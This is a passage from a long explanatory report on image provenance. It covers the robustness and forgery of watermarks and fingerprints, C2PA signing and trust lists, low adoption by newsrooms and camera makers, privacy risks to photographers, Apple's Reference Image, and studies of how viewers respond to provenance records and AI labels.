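In 16 of the 20 favourable combinations, the attached manifest validates, so the watermark and fingerprint are not needed. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. All 20 therefore depend on an exact hash match. They make up a third of the possible combinations, but this does not show what share of pictures would qualify. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no provenance until more people use C2PA.

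A fingerprint alone never produced high confidence. Its main weakness is that false matches become more likely as the database grows. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested fingerprints on about 99,000 reference images, mostly product photographs, with thresholds that allowed one false match per 10 million comparisons. At that rate, they could expect about one false match for every hundred unregistered pictures, while a database of 100 million images would produce about ten for each picture. With those thresholds, the best fingerprint with a permissive licence identified 65.0 per cent of altered copies.

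Watermarks and fingerprints fail in different circumstances, and together they covered 69 per cent of the altered image copies in the benchmark. But adding a watermark can change the fingerprint. For 62.0 per cent of images, it changed the ISCC code, a standard fingerprint, too much to match the original. A publisher that uses both should probably compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark, or store fingerprints from before and after.

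Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. This would prevent the newspaper's name from appearing on the altered placard. But people who see an ordinary recompressed copy in a feed would get no provenance information, even when the watermark had correctly identified its source. For AI edits, a cautious compromise would be to show the published version next to the copy and state that the two files differ.

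### Ordinary processing and determined adversaries

Researchers usually test robustness against the changes pictures undergo in normal use, and the best systems do well. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of its watermark that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 common types of alteration, such as crops, filters and added text. The detector found 99.98 per cent of the marks at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. When each alteration was at its strongest setting, it found 99.72 per cent.

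These are Google's results for its own product. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a platform that scanned ten million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them, so it would need a stricter threshold to label pictures automatically.

The identifier is more easily damaged than the watermark that carries it. Under the strongest combinations of alterations, SynthID-O still detected 98.06 per cent of the watermarks but read only 89.46 per cent of the 136 bits correctly, an average of about 14 errors per picture. With that many errors, a platform might learn that a picture came from a Google system but be unable to find its record.

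Souček and colleagues tested Pixel Seal on photographs that had been cropped, darkened and compressed. It recovered 94 per cent of the bits, compared with 53 per cent for one version of TrustMark, which is close to guessing. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, no version of TrustMark did better than chance after a picture was cropped to a quarter of its area. Someone who cuts one face out of a group photograph would therefore lose TrustMark's link to the record, even without meaning to.

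Pixel Seal did worse on video. After a similar combination of changes, it recovered about 70 per cent of the bits in AI-generated clips and 68 per cent in another set, both below the 75 per cent threshold. Lowering the threshold to 180 matching bits would help, and would still accept fewer than one unmarked clip in a billion if the coin-toss assumption held.

A watermark that survives normal use may not survive an attack. Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, compared 32 watermarking methods under 34 kinds of distortion and attack, and found that some methods that coped well with ordinary distortions were highly vulnerable to overwriting by another watermark. Overwriting could also happen without bad intent. In the demonstration picture, the generative fill tool might add its own mark before the newsroom adds another. Young and colleagues note that detection errors increase when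 several systems mark the same file.

In a NeurIPS 2024 competition, teams tried to remove invisible watermarks from images. The winning entry removed nearly all of them with very little loss of image quality. The contest predates the published versions of Pixel Seal and SynthID-Image, so it doesn't measure how well those systems resist attack, but it shows that watermarks designed to survive everyday editing could fail against a skilled team.

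A theorem suggests that no design will solve this completely. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without significantly reducing the quality of the output. It proves that such a watermark is impossible under two main assumptions, that the attacker can judge whether an altered output is still good and can make changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping it good. The attacker does not need the secret key. Zhang and colleagues expect these assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve.

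The theorem rules out a guarantee against all such attackers. It does not imply that watermarks fail in normal use, or that removing one is always easy. It also concerns the output of generative models, where quality means how well the output responds to a prompt. Many different pictures are equally good responses to "a sunset", so an attacker has a lot of freedom to change the image. A forger passing off an altered news photograph must keep it looking like that particular scene, so the theorem may apply less directly. But the competition suggests that this constraint does little to protect the watermark.

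Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Young and colleagues expect that using watermarks to recover lost records will help against hobbyists but not against governments or other sophisticated adversaries. They think California's requirement that disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" is infeasible. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that AI was not involved, especially since people can choose a generator that never adds one.

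### A genuine mark on the wrong picture

An attacker may also want to add a watermark. If someone copies a mark from one picture to another, the detector can read a valid identifier that belongs to a different file. A forged AI flag could discredit a real photograph of police violence, and a forged newspaper identifier could make an invented scene more credible. Young and colleagues consider such forgery difficult but not impossible.

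Comparing hashes protects a reader who requires an exact match, because the forged picture's hash will differ from the one in the recovered manifest. It does not help with recompressed copies, whose hashes also differ, or with a flag that has no manifest.

Gowal and colleagues also train the embedder to make each pattern depend on the picture, so that a pattern from one image is less likely to work on another. They suggest requiring both the watermark and a stored fingerprint of the picture to match, so that the forger of an invented scene would need to fool both systems. This requirement would not stop someone who changed only the placard, since a good fingerprint tolerates small edits.

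### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A watermark can also help when the manifest is present but incomplete. *Authenticated Contradictions* describes an AI-generated image that carries a watermark from its generator and then passes through a signing program, which records a human edit and omits any mention of AI. The manifest is valid and the watermark is intact, but they support opposite conclusions. The study calls such an image an authenticated fake.

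The researchers tested this with 500 images generated by Stable Diffusion XL. They made seven versions of each, for a total of 3,500. One version had neither a watermark nor a manifest, one had only a Pixel Seal watermark, and one had the watermark and an honest manifest. The other four had the watermark and a misleading manifest, and three of these had also gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing.

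The Content Credentials Verify site described the same watermarked picture as AI-generated or as human-edited, depending on which manifest was attached. It did not check for the watermark. The study's audit reads both signals and compares them:

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence from either |
| No | Yes | Evidence of AI, but no history |
| Yes | No | The manifest is the only evidence |
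| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The two agree |
| Yes, but it does not disclose AI | Yes | The two contradict each other |

The audit classified all 3,500 images correctly. Even in the altered versions, at least 90 per cent of the bits matched in every image, above the 75 per cent threshold.

Perfect accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers controlled both the watermark and the signing. They used a single robust watermark, signed with certificates they had made, tested only still images, and did not test platforms' moderation systems. They also included no pictures with a valid manifest but no watermark, the third row of the table. An authentic photograph from a signing camera would fall in that row, so the study did not measure how often the audit would wrongly flag one.

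The audit would need a change before it could handle AI-modified media. It counts a manifest as disclosing AI only if the digital source type is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the value for something made entirely by a model. The editing program used on the demonstration picture correctly recorded "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia". If the fill tool had also added an AI watermark, the audit as described would treat this correct record as a contradiction. A better version would accept every AI-related value. It would also trace the ingredients back, because the newsroom manifest does not mention AI.

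*Authenticated Contradictions* states that the C2PA specification allows signers to omit AI origin, but the coalition's July 2026 guidance makes the digital source type mandatory for AI generation and AI edits. A strict validator should in any case reject the study's misleading manifest, because the manifest's only action is "edited", which cannot be the first action listed.

This does not close the gap. A program could record "opened" as the first action, list the AI image as an ingredient of unknown provenance, and truthfully record a person's edits. Because the program has not used AI itself, the rule about AI edits would not apply. The study proposes that C2PA require signing programs to check for existing watermarks before they sign, which would catch this case if the program had access to the right detector.

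The study's approach also conflicts with Microsoft's. In Young and colleagues' procedure, a checker that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash can stop there, and all 16 such combinations rate as high confidence whatever the watermark shows. This is reasonable if the signer is trustworthy and did the work in a secure system, but it fails when the signer has left something out. Checking both the manifest and the watermark takes more work, but an auditor looking for undisclosed AI edits would need to do it.

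### Who may run the detector

Outsiders can carry out such an audit only if they can use the detectors. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a company's own staff can read, from restricted ones, which selected partners can read, and public ones, which anyone can read.

The case for open access is that people could check a company's labels without relying on the company. Meta released Pixel Seal's code and trained model, so Kazempourradi and colleagues could measure its errors on their own pictures. A journalist could run an open detector on a laptop without uploading a sensitive file. When only the owner can run the detector, outsiders must accept the detector's results and can't find out how often it wrongly flags genuine photographs.

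A public detector also lets an adversary check whether an attempt to remove or forge a mark has worked. Young and colleagues want further protection, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before companies make detectors public. Gowal and colleagues add that publishing the models themselves makes removal particularly easy and forgery a greater concern. The owner can update a detector at any time, but a weakness in the embedder is hard to repair because pictures already in circulation keep their old marks.

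Google has taken a middle course. In October 2025, its service for checking images for SynthID marks was available to trusted testers. By September 2026, the Maastricht and St. Gallen researchers could use Google's tool to find marks that had survived on social media. A service like this lets Google limit checks per user, which slows an adversary's repeated testing. But those limits would also slow an auditor who wanted to check 100,000 posts. An independent body could have a higher limit if someone could decide fairly who qualifies.

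Gowal and colleagues hope eventually to let anyone detect a watermark by putting a cryptographic signature inside it. A reader could verify the signature with a public key but could not use that key to make new marks. However, a common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, almost four times the capacity of SynthID-O, and a single wrong bit would invalidate it. The watermark would also need extra bits for error correction, which would make it more visible or less robust.

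## Why do so few cameras, tools and newsrooms sign their files?

A watermark can lead a reader back to a record only if somebody made one, and most news photographs reach readers without one. IPTC's Metawatch monitor checks every month how much metadata remains in the photographs on major news sites. On 1 July 2026 it found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 per cent, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026).

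### What Metawatch counts

Metawatch takes a list of major publishers around the world and downloads the main picture from up to 20 of each publisher's articles from the past 30 days. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) notes that the main picture is the one most likely to have come from a news agency with its credit intact, so the sample probably makes publishers look better than they are.

The result describes what readers receive, which can differ from what newsrooms sign. A publisher could sign every picture and still score zero if its delivery network deleted the manifests, and IPTC acknowledges that an outsider can hardly tell this from never signing. Metawatch also covers only photographs, so it leaves out France Télévisions, which began signing its midday and evening television bulletins in September 2025 and was the first news provider to do so routinely, according to IPTC.

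OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. None carried a camera maker's signature. IPTC's four came from its own website, and the other 11 were on sites in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Mauritania, Chad, Cameroon, Japan and Nepal. So the most common signer on the news sites was an AI company. Two of the 15 records no longer validated. One had an expired certificate, and the other picture had changed after signing, which IPTC usually attributes to a delivery network re-encoding the file.

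The share has since risen. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports 0.54 per cent on 1 November, or about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 publishers in 122 countries. That is more than double the July figure, but one or two publishers changing a setting could account for most of the increase.

Older metadata is little more common, although it needs no certificate. In November, 9.9 per cent of the images had any IPTC fields, and Metawatch found none on images from 377 of the 477 publishers. A 2018 IMATAG study found no embedded metadata in 80 per cent of editorial images, and Metawatch's figure for September 2026 was 89.3 per cent. The two studies sampled images differently, so the rise may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement. Individual publishers can improve, as USA Today did. IMATAG found credits on none of its images in 2019, whereas Metawatch found them on between 74 and 95 per cent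 in four runs in 2026. Over those runs, nine publishers went from having no metadata to having some, and 18 went from having some to having none.

### Why AI generators sign and cameras mostly don't

OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach Content Credentials to the media their AI systems generate, as IPTC notes. Others joined them in 2026, including the music generator Suno, the image generator Ideogram and Anthropic's Claude.

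Signing is easy for companies that run AI generators. They make every file on their own servers, so one signing system and one well-guarded key can cover all their output. The files have no earlier history to preserve and no photographer to protect. These companies also benefit from signing before anyone else adopts it, because they can tell regulators that they mark their output.

A camera maker has to put a signing key in every device it sells. Owners then keep the camera for years, often use it offline, and can take it apart. If somebody finds a fault, the maker may have to withdraw the certificates of honest users too, as Nikon did. Several makers have sold signing cameras anyway, and IPTC's list includes models from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* presents Sony's PXW-Z300 video camera and Google's Pixel 10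 as signs that the technology has reached real products. The initiative also reports more than 6,000 members, though membership measures interest rather than how many files are signed.

By mid-2026, C2PA's conformance programme had approved phone apps such as Google's Pixel Camera and ProofMode, but no dedicated camera and no desktop editing program, not even Photoshop, whose maker Adobe helped to found C2PA. A professional photographer using a dedicated camera and a desktop editor therefore could not produce a picture with a fully trusted credential, though someone with an approved phone could.

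### Certificates and rival trust lists

Kaptur's *Content Provenance Grows Up* (2026) reports that a company could once join the interim trust list by doing little more than emailing its certificate. Now an applicant signs a legal agreement, supplies diagrams and documentation, and answers reviewers' questions, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*.

Makers that have not passed cannot get certificates under the official list, so they use old interim ones or run lists of their own:

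| Product | Trust list that covers its certificate |
|---|---|
| Google's Pixel Camera, ProofMode | C2PA's official list |
| Leica's cameras, Photoshop, Samsung's photo editor | C2PA's interim list, now frozen |
| Sony's cameras | Sony's own list |
| Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | Canon's own list |

A validator using only the official list will report a genuine Canon photograph as intact but not trusted. For a better answer, a picture editor has to know which company's list to check. IPTC explained in April that its checking site deals with this by showing results against three lists.

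The interim certificates will cause trouble again when they expire. The one used by Capture One, a photo-editing program, expires in May 2027. Its maker must then have an approved product or sign with a certificate that most validators won't recognise. Camera makers have a harder job, because they must get new certificates into cameras that people already own. C2PA also encourages software makers to display the older credentials differently from official ones, so pictures from companies that adopted the standard early may rank below those from companies that waited. At IPTC's April summit in Toronto, Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, pointed out that products built on early versions of the standard no longer work with recent validators.

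To add its own name to the record, a newsroom also has to buy a certificate for signing identity assertions, which IPTC says costs between hundreds and low thousands of dollars or euros a year. To get a certificate that identifies it as a verified news publisher, the newsroom must first complete a questionnaire and receive IPTC's approval. IPTC lists seven commercial signing services but knew of only one of them with built-in support for signed identity assertions.

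The price matters mostly to small publishers. A local site that pays 1,000 dollars a year and publishes 500 photographs spends two dollars on each, while an agency that pays the same and publishes a million spends a tenth of a cent. For larger newsrooms, IPTC expects most of the cost to come from adding signing to the production system.

### Records that break inside the newsroom

Newsrooms build their production systems from many companies' products, often over decades, and a provenance record has to survive all of them. According to Kaptur, older tools delete metadata when they import a file. Converting the file and sending it through a delivery network can then remove metadata too, as a platform's upload system can. Kaptur concludes that most newsrooms cannot yet maintain an unbroken record from camera to viewer.

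In a demonstration in Toronto, CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union took video from a Sony camera that signs its files, through Adobe Premiere, to a video player that displayed the provenance record. But signing the finished video required a custom-built tool, and few local papers have engineers to make one.

At the same summit, speakers presented a framework that drew on more than 20 media organisations. It advises newsrooms to add their signature at publication rather than when a file arrives, because later steps would otherwise overwrite it. This is much easier, since only the last program in the chain has to work properly. But as with clean slate stamping, the newsroom itself would have to find out about earlier AI edits and disclose them.

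A signing system can't supply the history of a file that arrived without one. The Toronto framework distinguishes between material from verified internal sources and outside material, such as a witness's phone video, which newsroom staff have to verify by hand before using. Outside footage is often the most important in breaking news, and it is also the most likely to have come through a platform that deleted its provenance record.

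### Archives and open-source tools

Archives have the same problem with nearly everything they own. If a newspaper scans a print from 1985 and signs the scan, the manifest can show that the newspaper opened a file of unknown provenance in 2026, but not whether somebody retouched the negative in 1986. A documentary made from such pictures would have a valid credential with gaps in most of its history.

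Signing an old picture is still useful if the archive adds a trusted time-stamp. A time-stamp from 2026 proves that the picture existed by then, so an AI model from 2030 can't have made it. This evidence becomes more valuable as generators improve, but an archive can't backdate it. The archive therefore has to pay for signing now, although the benefit goes mainly to future readers.

Open-source editing programs face a different obstacle. A signature is reliable only if the key stays secret and the program using it behaves as approved. If the developers put a key in the published code, anyone could copy it and sign anything. If each user's copy obtained its own key, the certificate authority would need to know that the user had not changed the program, but open-source licences exist partly to allow such changes. A volunteer project may also have no company to sign C2PA's legal agreement.

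ProofMode is open-source and has passed the programme, so open code isn't an absolute bar. But on Android it requires a Google service that checks whether the app and the phone are genuine, and desktop programs have no equally common service. IPTC plans a minimal signing product that publishers could reuse instead of writing their own, but it would not help a photographer who edits in a free program at home.

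### Waiting for someone else to go first

Even companies that could afford to sign their files have had little reason to hurry. In May 2025 the watermarking company Digimarc released a browser extension that displays Content Credentials on web pages. After two weeks, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* judged it mostly useless, because almost no photographs online had credentials. PetaPixel had also asked every camera manufacturer about C2PA over the previous year. Camera makers and news publications were each waiting for the other to adopt the system.

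Low adoption can last because neither camera makers nor newsrooms have a reason to invest alone. Suppose it costs a camera maker 3 units to sign files and a newsroom 3 units to use the signatures, and each earns 10 only if the other also invests. Each gains 7 if both invest, but either one loses 3 if it invests alone.

When platforms delete provenance records, camera makers and newsrooms also lose the reason to adopt signing together. If only a fifth of the audience receives the record and the reward shrinks in proportion, each side spends 3 to earn 2. In that case, agreeing on a joint launch date wouldn't be enough unless platforms also kept the records.

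Some organisations can avoid this problem. Google makes the phone, the camera app and the photo editor, and owns YouTube, so it can benefit from signing its own files. Public broadcasters depend less on commercial returns, which may explain why France Télévisions and Ukraine's public broadcaster were among the first newsrooms to sign. According to IPTC, a Japanese broadcaster also revealed in October that it had used C2PA in production for a year.

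### Samsung's decision to sign only AI edits

Samsung adopted C2PA on its Galaxy S25 phones in early 2025, but the phones attached a record only to pictures the owner had edited with AI. PetaPixel called this backward, because the system's founders had wanted to prove that real photographs were real. In July 2026, IPTC still described the S25 as signing AI-edited images.

A viewer can learn almost nothing from a missing record. Suppose owners of such phones take 1,000 photographs and edit 100 of them with AI, and only a fifth of records survive distribution. Then 20 pictures arrive with an AI record, and 80 of the other 980 are also AI-edited. A viewer who sees no AI record can therefore lower their estimate of the chance of an AI edit only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

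If the phones signed everything, 200 pictures would arrive with a record, and 180 of those records would show a camera capture with no AI edit. The other 800 would still be uninformative because they would arrive without a record. But a person who had filmed something important could keep the original file and show its signature to a newspaper or a court. The owner of an S25 can't do that with an unedited photograph.

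Samsung's choice also gives owners a reason to remove the record, because the only record they can get may count against their picture. The software engineer Goedecke similarly argues that the EU AI Act's duty to tag only AI images is useless by itself.

Samsung's approach has some merit. Most people's photographs never need proof, and an unsigned photograph has no signature that could reveal anything about the phone's owner. A better design would let the owner turn on signing for every picture when proof matters.

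### When signing puts the photographer at risk

A signed record is dangerous for some photographers. Someone who films soldiers beating a prisoner may want the world to know the footage is real without letting the army find out who shot it.

A signature can identify a person even when the record contains no name. If a camera uses the same certificate for every picture, anyone can see which pictures came from that camera. If a photographer posted a wedding picture under her own name and a protest picture anonymously, the matching certificates would identify her. Serial numbers and detailed locations allow the same comparison.

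World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (September 2025) warns that a product could override C2PA's opt-in design and its rules on redaction. It also quotes C2PA's own assessment of possible harms, which acknowledges that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that state actors might abuse the system. The assessment also mentions loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. The review does not cover the conformance programme, which opened as the research was ending.

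WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (June 2026) describes a filmmaker exposed by a default setting. Her software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the switch to stop this is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened.

Other scenarios involve governments. A state could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can have verified credentials. The C2PA specification already allows mandatory identity assertions, so it would not need to change. An official could accidentally cause the same harm by making credentials compulsory without understanding the other effects. In another scenario, a state collects the records from pictures a photographer has published over several months and uses the times and places to work out her movements, which no single picture would have revealed.

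The cases Masnick quotes at length are invented, not reports of people whom credentials have exposed. So few signed photographs are in circulation that there has been little for anyone to exploit. But a photographer deciding whether to turn on signing has to consider how people might use the file in ten years, and a record is hard to withdraw once others have copied it.

### The safeguards and their limits

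C2PA has taken several of these concerns into account. It says it based part of its harms assessment on WITNESS's work. According to IPTC, the core standard has left out identity since version 2.0. Before that, C2PA's technical specification allowed a signer's identity to be "a pseudonym, completely anonymous", or that of a device. C2PA's guidance also suggests that a creator can keep a detailed manifest for internal use and publish a redacted one.

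Software makers don't have to offer these options, and many of their tools still handle redaction poorly. An opt-in system also stops being voluntary in practice if a distributor refuses unsigned work, which is why WITNESS's filmmaker had the software. The conformance programme could help by requiring products to leave names out unless the user chooses to add them, and to display the full record before exporting a file.

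A photographer can also prove her identity in private to a news organisation, which then signs the published picture. Paul Reinitz, a consultant who used to work for Getty Images, recommends this in IPTC's guide because he thinks nobody can have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity. The arrangement suits people whom a newsroom already knows. A bystander with no press contacts would have to find an organisation willing to deal with her and trust it with her name.

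Reinitz's claim is also too strong if authenticity means only that a real camera took the picture. The Pixel 10's single-use certificates already let a phone prove this without letting strangers link the owner's photographs to one another. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes approaches ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer documenting human rights abuses wants to disclose her agency but not her name. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that she holds a certificate from the agency without revealing which one.

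Full anonymity makes it harder to respond to abuse, because nobody can tell which certificate to withdraw if a forged picture can't be traced to the device that signed it. The system would need a way to block one dishonest signer without identifying the honest ones, and it would have to work for millions of cameras. *Anonymous C2PA*, published by Merrill and Scheffler in November 2026, examines whether this is feasible at that scale.

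### Suspicion of unsigned work

Photographers who refuse to sign their images may later find those images distrusted. PetaPixel argues that once all real images have credentials, people should distrust any image without them. IPTC similarly hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. The World Privacy Forum considers this a risk, because missing metadata can count against a file even though the standard is supposed to be voluntary.

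Distrusting every unsigned file would be absurd at present, because it would cast doubt on more than 99 per cent of the photographs on major news sites, according to Metawatch's November figures. It would become tempting if, say, 80 per cent were signed, but the other 20 per cent would probably come disproportionately from people with old cameras, users of free software, small publishers that could not afford to integrate signing, and photographers who had removed a record to protect somebody.

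The burden would also fall unevenly between countries. Metawatch scores each picture on four basic fields: creator, copyright, caption and credit line. In 63 of 121 countries, every publisher it sampled scored zero. If those newsrooms cannot keep a photographer's name attached to a picture, they're unlikely to keep a signed manifest attached, and readers who distrust pictures without one would distrust the whole country's press.

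The significance of a missing credential depends on whether the file should have had one. France Télévisions signs every bulletin it publishes on a special page of its site, so a missing credential on one of those bulletins is worth investigating. A phone video from Chad without a credential is not, since hardly any such video has one. A publisher's announced signing policy is therefore as important as its signature, and a photographer who never promised to sign loses no credibility by not doing so.

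### Apple's Reference Image

In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image, an opt-in mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that proves a photograph is real and addresses both forgery and identification. Apple (2026) presents it as an alternative to approaches based on C2PA, which it criticises for attaching provenance after capture. With those approaches, someone who tampers with an image before it is signed, or at any later stage of editing, can deceive viewers, who have no way to notice.

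Apple's sensor signs the raw pixel data and its own metadata immediately after capture. The phone's security chip signs a few other details, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom. Apple calls the combined result a secure digital negative.

The negative also has two time-stamps. The phone regularly requests a signed time from Apple's servers, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest. After taking a picture, it requests another. If the phone received a time-stamp at 14:00, took the picture at 14:08 and received the next time-stamp at 14:09, the record would prove that the owner took the picture between 14:00 and 14:09. If the phone had been out of range for three days, the two times would be at least three days apart. The record would still be accurate, but less useful for showing when an event such as a bridge collapse happened.

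Raw sensor data isn't a viewable picture, so the owner can choose to have Apple "develop" it. The phone sends the raw data to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple has designed so that not even its own staff can see the data. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone, and do only the processing needed to make the picture visible. They then add Apple's signature to the result. Gregory, who works for WITNESS and had a briefing from Apple before the launch, says that every Reference Image has this signature.

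The shared signature protects the photographer. The sensor's unique key signs only the negative, while the published picture shows only that some iPhone took it. Apple promises that outsiders can't tell whether two Reference Images came from the same device, and the scheme doesn't use the phone's location. But Apple can revoke every image from a sensor whose pictures look suspicious, so some person or system must be able to link those images. The promise is therefore strongest against outsiders. People who need protection from Apple, or from a government that could compel it, have to rely on the design of its servers.

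The owner ends up with two pictures, which is the most useful feature for AI-modified media. If she uses AI to remove a bystander from her normal photograph, the Reference Image will still show him. An outsider who has both can compare them without trusting the editing program to have declared the right region. But Reference Image keeps no log of edits, so it can't show which tool made a change, or when. It also doesn't help if the owner publishes only the edited version. If she removed the bystander to protect him, sharing the Reference Image would expose him.

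The system does not appear to work with C2PA. PhotoWorkout examined a test version of Apple's software before the launch and reported in *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* that it did not use Content Credentials. An editing program that supports only C2PA would presumably treat a Reference Image as a file of unknown provenance. C2PA could fix this by letting validators accept Apple's signature on an ingredient, if Apple allowed others to check it. For now, owners compare the two versions on the phone itself, though Apple has promised that viewers from other companies will follow.

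## What do people make of provenance labels?

Apple's comparison view and Content Credentials panels are useful only if the people who open them draw the right conclusion. Researchers usually test this with mock social media feeds. They show some people posts with a provenance record or an AI label, show other people the same posts without it, and compare how much each group believes the posts. There is much more evidence about labels than about records.

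### How viewers read a provenance record

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested C2PA-style records on 595 people in the US and UK. Participants rated nine posts in a mock Twitter feed, then rated them again after each post gained an icon that opened a panel of signers, dates and edits. The panels had only two or three entries because people in pilot tests found longer ones confusing. The invented demonstration picture has three manifests, so it would be at that limit.

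Two posts were deceptive composites, made by combining several pictures. Once people could see the provenance record, trust in these posts fell, as intended, by 0.65 and 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and belief in their claims fell by 0.82 and 0.92 points.

They did less well with genuine pictures. Belief in two unaltered lifestyle posts rose by 0.21 points on average, but people's beliefs became no more accurate. Judging by the figures, one post made an accurate claim and the other a misleading one, and a clean record seems to have raised belief in both equally. One of the study's examples of a misleading claim concerns a genuine photograph of a meteor that only seems to be falling into a volcano.

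About half the participants saw feeds in which some records were incomplete, because somebody had edited the file in a program without C2PA support, or invalid, because of tampering. Truthful posts lost 0.53 points of trust when their record was incomplete and 1.14 when it was invalid, which was more than either deceptive composite lost with an intact record. This matters because credentials can also break without tampering.

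Participants rated their own understanding of the panels 4.11 out of 5. But one wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source", and another took Adobe's name to mean that somebody had manipulated the picture. Several asked for red and green icons to show what to trust. Feng and colleagues advise against this for now, because viewers would probably take a red icon as a judgment on the picture, when it refers to the provenance record.

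Everyone saw the posts without records first, so seeing them a second time may explain part of the change. C2PA funded the work, and two of the researchers were at Adobe. The experiment included no pictures edited with generative AI and no harmless composites, such as a photograph with a logo in the corner.

### Labels inform, but people take them as verdicts

People in experiments notice and remember labels. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants accurately recalled which statements came from videos labelled as deepfakes, and did so better than for videos labelled as real. Dilrukshi Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs in 2025 and found that all of them led people to think AI had made or edited the content, though trust in the label varied with the design.

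Whether this helps people judge what a post claims is a separate matter. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge 24 posts as true or false. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each group made true claims. One group saw no labels, one saw a correct "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong a third of the time. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not:

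| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More correct |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer correct |
| Human-made | False | Fewer correct |
| Human-made | True | No clear difference |

The benefit in the first row is small. Participants correctly rejected a false claim 84.9 per cent of the time when its AI image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not. The pattern suggests that people used the label as a shortcut, assuming that claims with labelled images were false and those with unlabelled images were true.

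The researchers also calculated sensitivity, a measure of how well somebody separates true claims from false ones regardless of how sceptical they are in general:

```
sensitivity = z(H) - z(F)
```

H is the share of true claims that the person believes, F is the share of false claims that they believe, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Participants were sceptical overall, so someone with average scores would believe about 41 per cent of true claims and 24 per cent of false ones without labels, and about 40 and 25 per cent with them. Participants were therefore very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when they saw labels, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

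About 76 per cent of participants who had seen the labels would like them on real platforms. Among participants whose labels were all correct, 67 per cent still thought that some AI images had gone unlabelled, although the question may have prompted this.

The posts that paired an AI image with a true claim were partly artificial, because the researchers could not find enough real ones and rewrote the captions of false posts. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people in total, that labels on AI images in political news posts reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Both studies recruited people to take surveys, but *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of UK adults, which should represent the population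 better. It found that labels similarly reduced the perceived accuracy of written articles.

ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment by Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang in which 433 people rated eight text posts about food safety and disease, written in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. The press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that labels made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. The second effect contradicts the result for false claims with AI images, so the finding may not carry over to photographs.

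### What happens to posts without a label

Google's worry that people will assume unlabelled pictures are free of AI has some experimental support. Psychologists found a similar "implied truth effect" with fact-checking labels, which made unchecked false headlines more believable.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), tested how labels affect belief in images among 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with images generated or altered with AI. In the groups with labels, three of the six AI images were labelled. Participants rated whether the event in the picture had happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A label lowered the rating of an AI image by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Exposure to labels raised the rating of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as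 much.

These figures give a rough idea of how many fakes a platform has to label before labelling helps. If it labels a share p of them, average belief in the fakes changes by:

```
0.019 x (1 - p) - 0.091 x p
```

Labels would need to reach more than about 17 per cent of fakes to reduce belief in them overall. Instagram labelled about 14 per cent of Indicator's uploads in March 2026. If labels reached a third of fakes, which is close to what the Maastricht and St. Gallen researchers found for deepfakes in August, belief would fall by about 0.018, a fifth of the effect on a single labelled image.

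The calculation assumes that the spillover is the same at any level of coverage, and it may overstate the problem. When Pawelczyk and colleagues separated the unlabelled images, trust rose by 0.024 for real photographs, which is welcome. The rise of 0.011 for AI images was not statistically significant. But the calculation leaves out older forms of deception, such as a genuine picture with a false caption, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people more gullible in these cases.

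The sample was well educated and had a mean age of about 31, so it provides little evidence about older users. Older participants gave AI images slightly higher authenticity ratings, even after the researchers controlled for internet skills.

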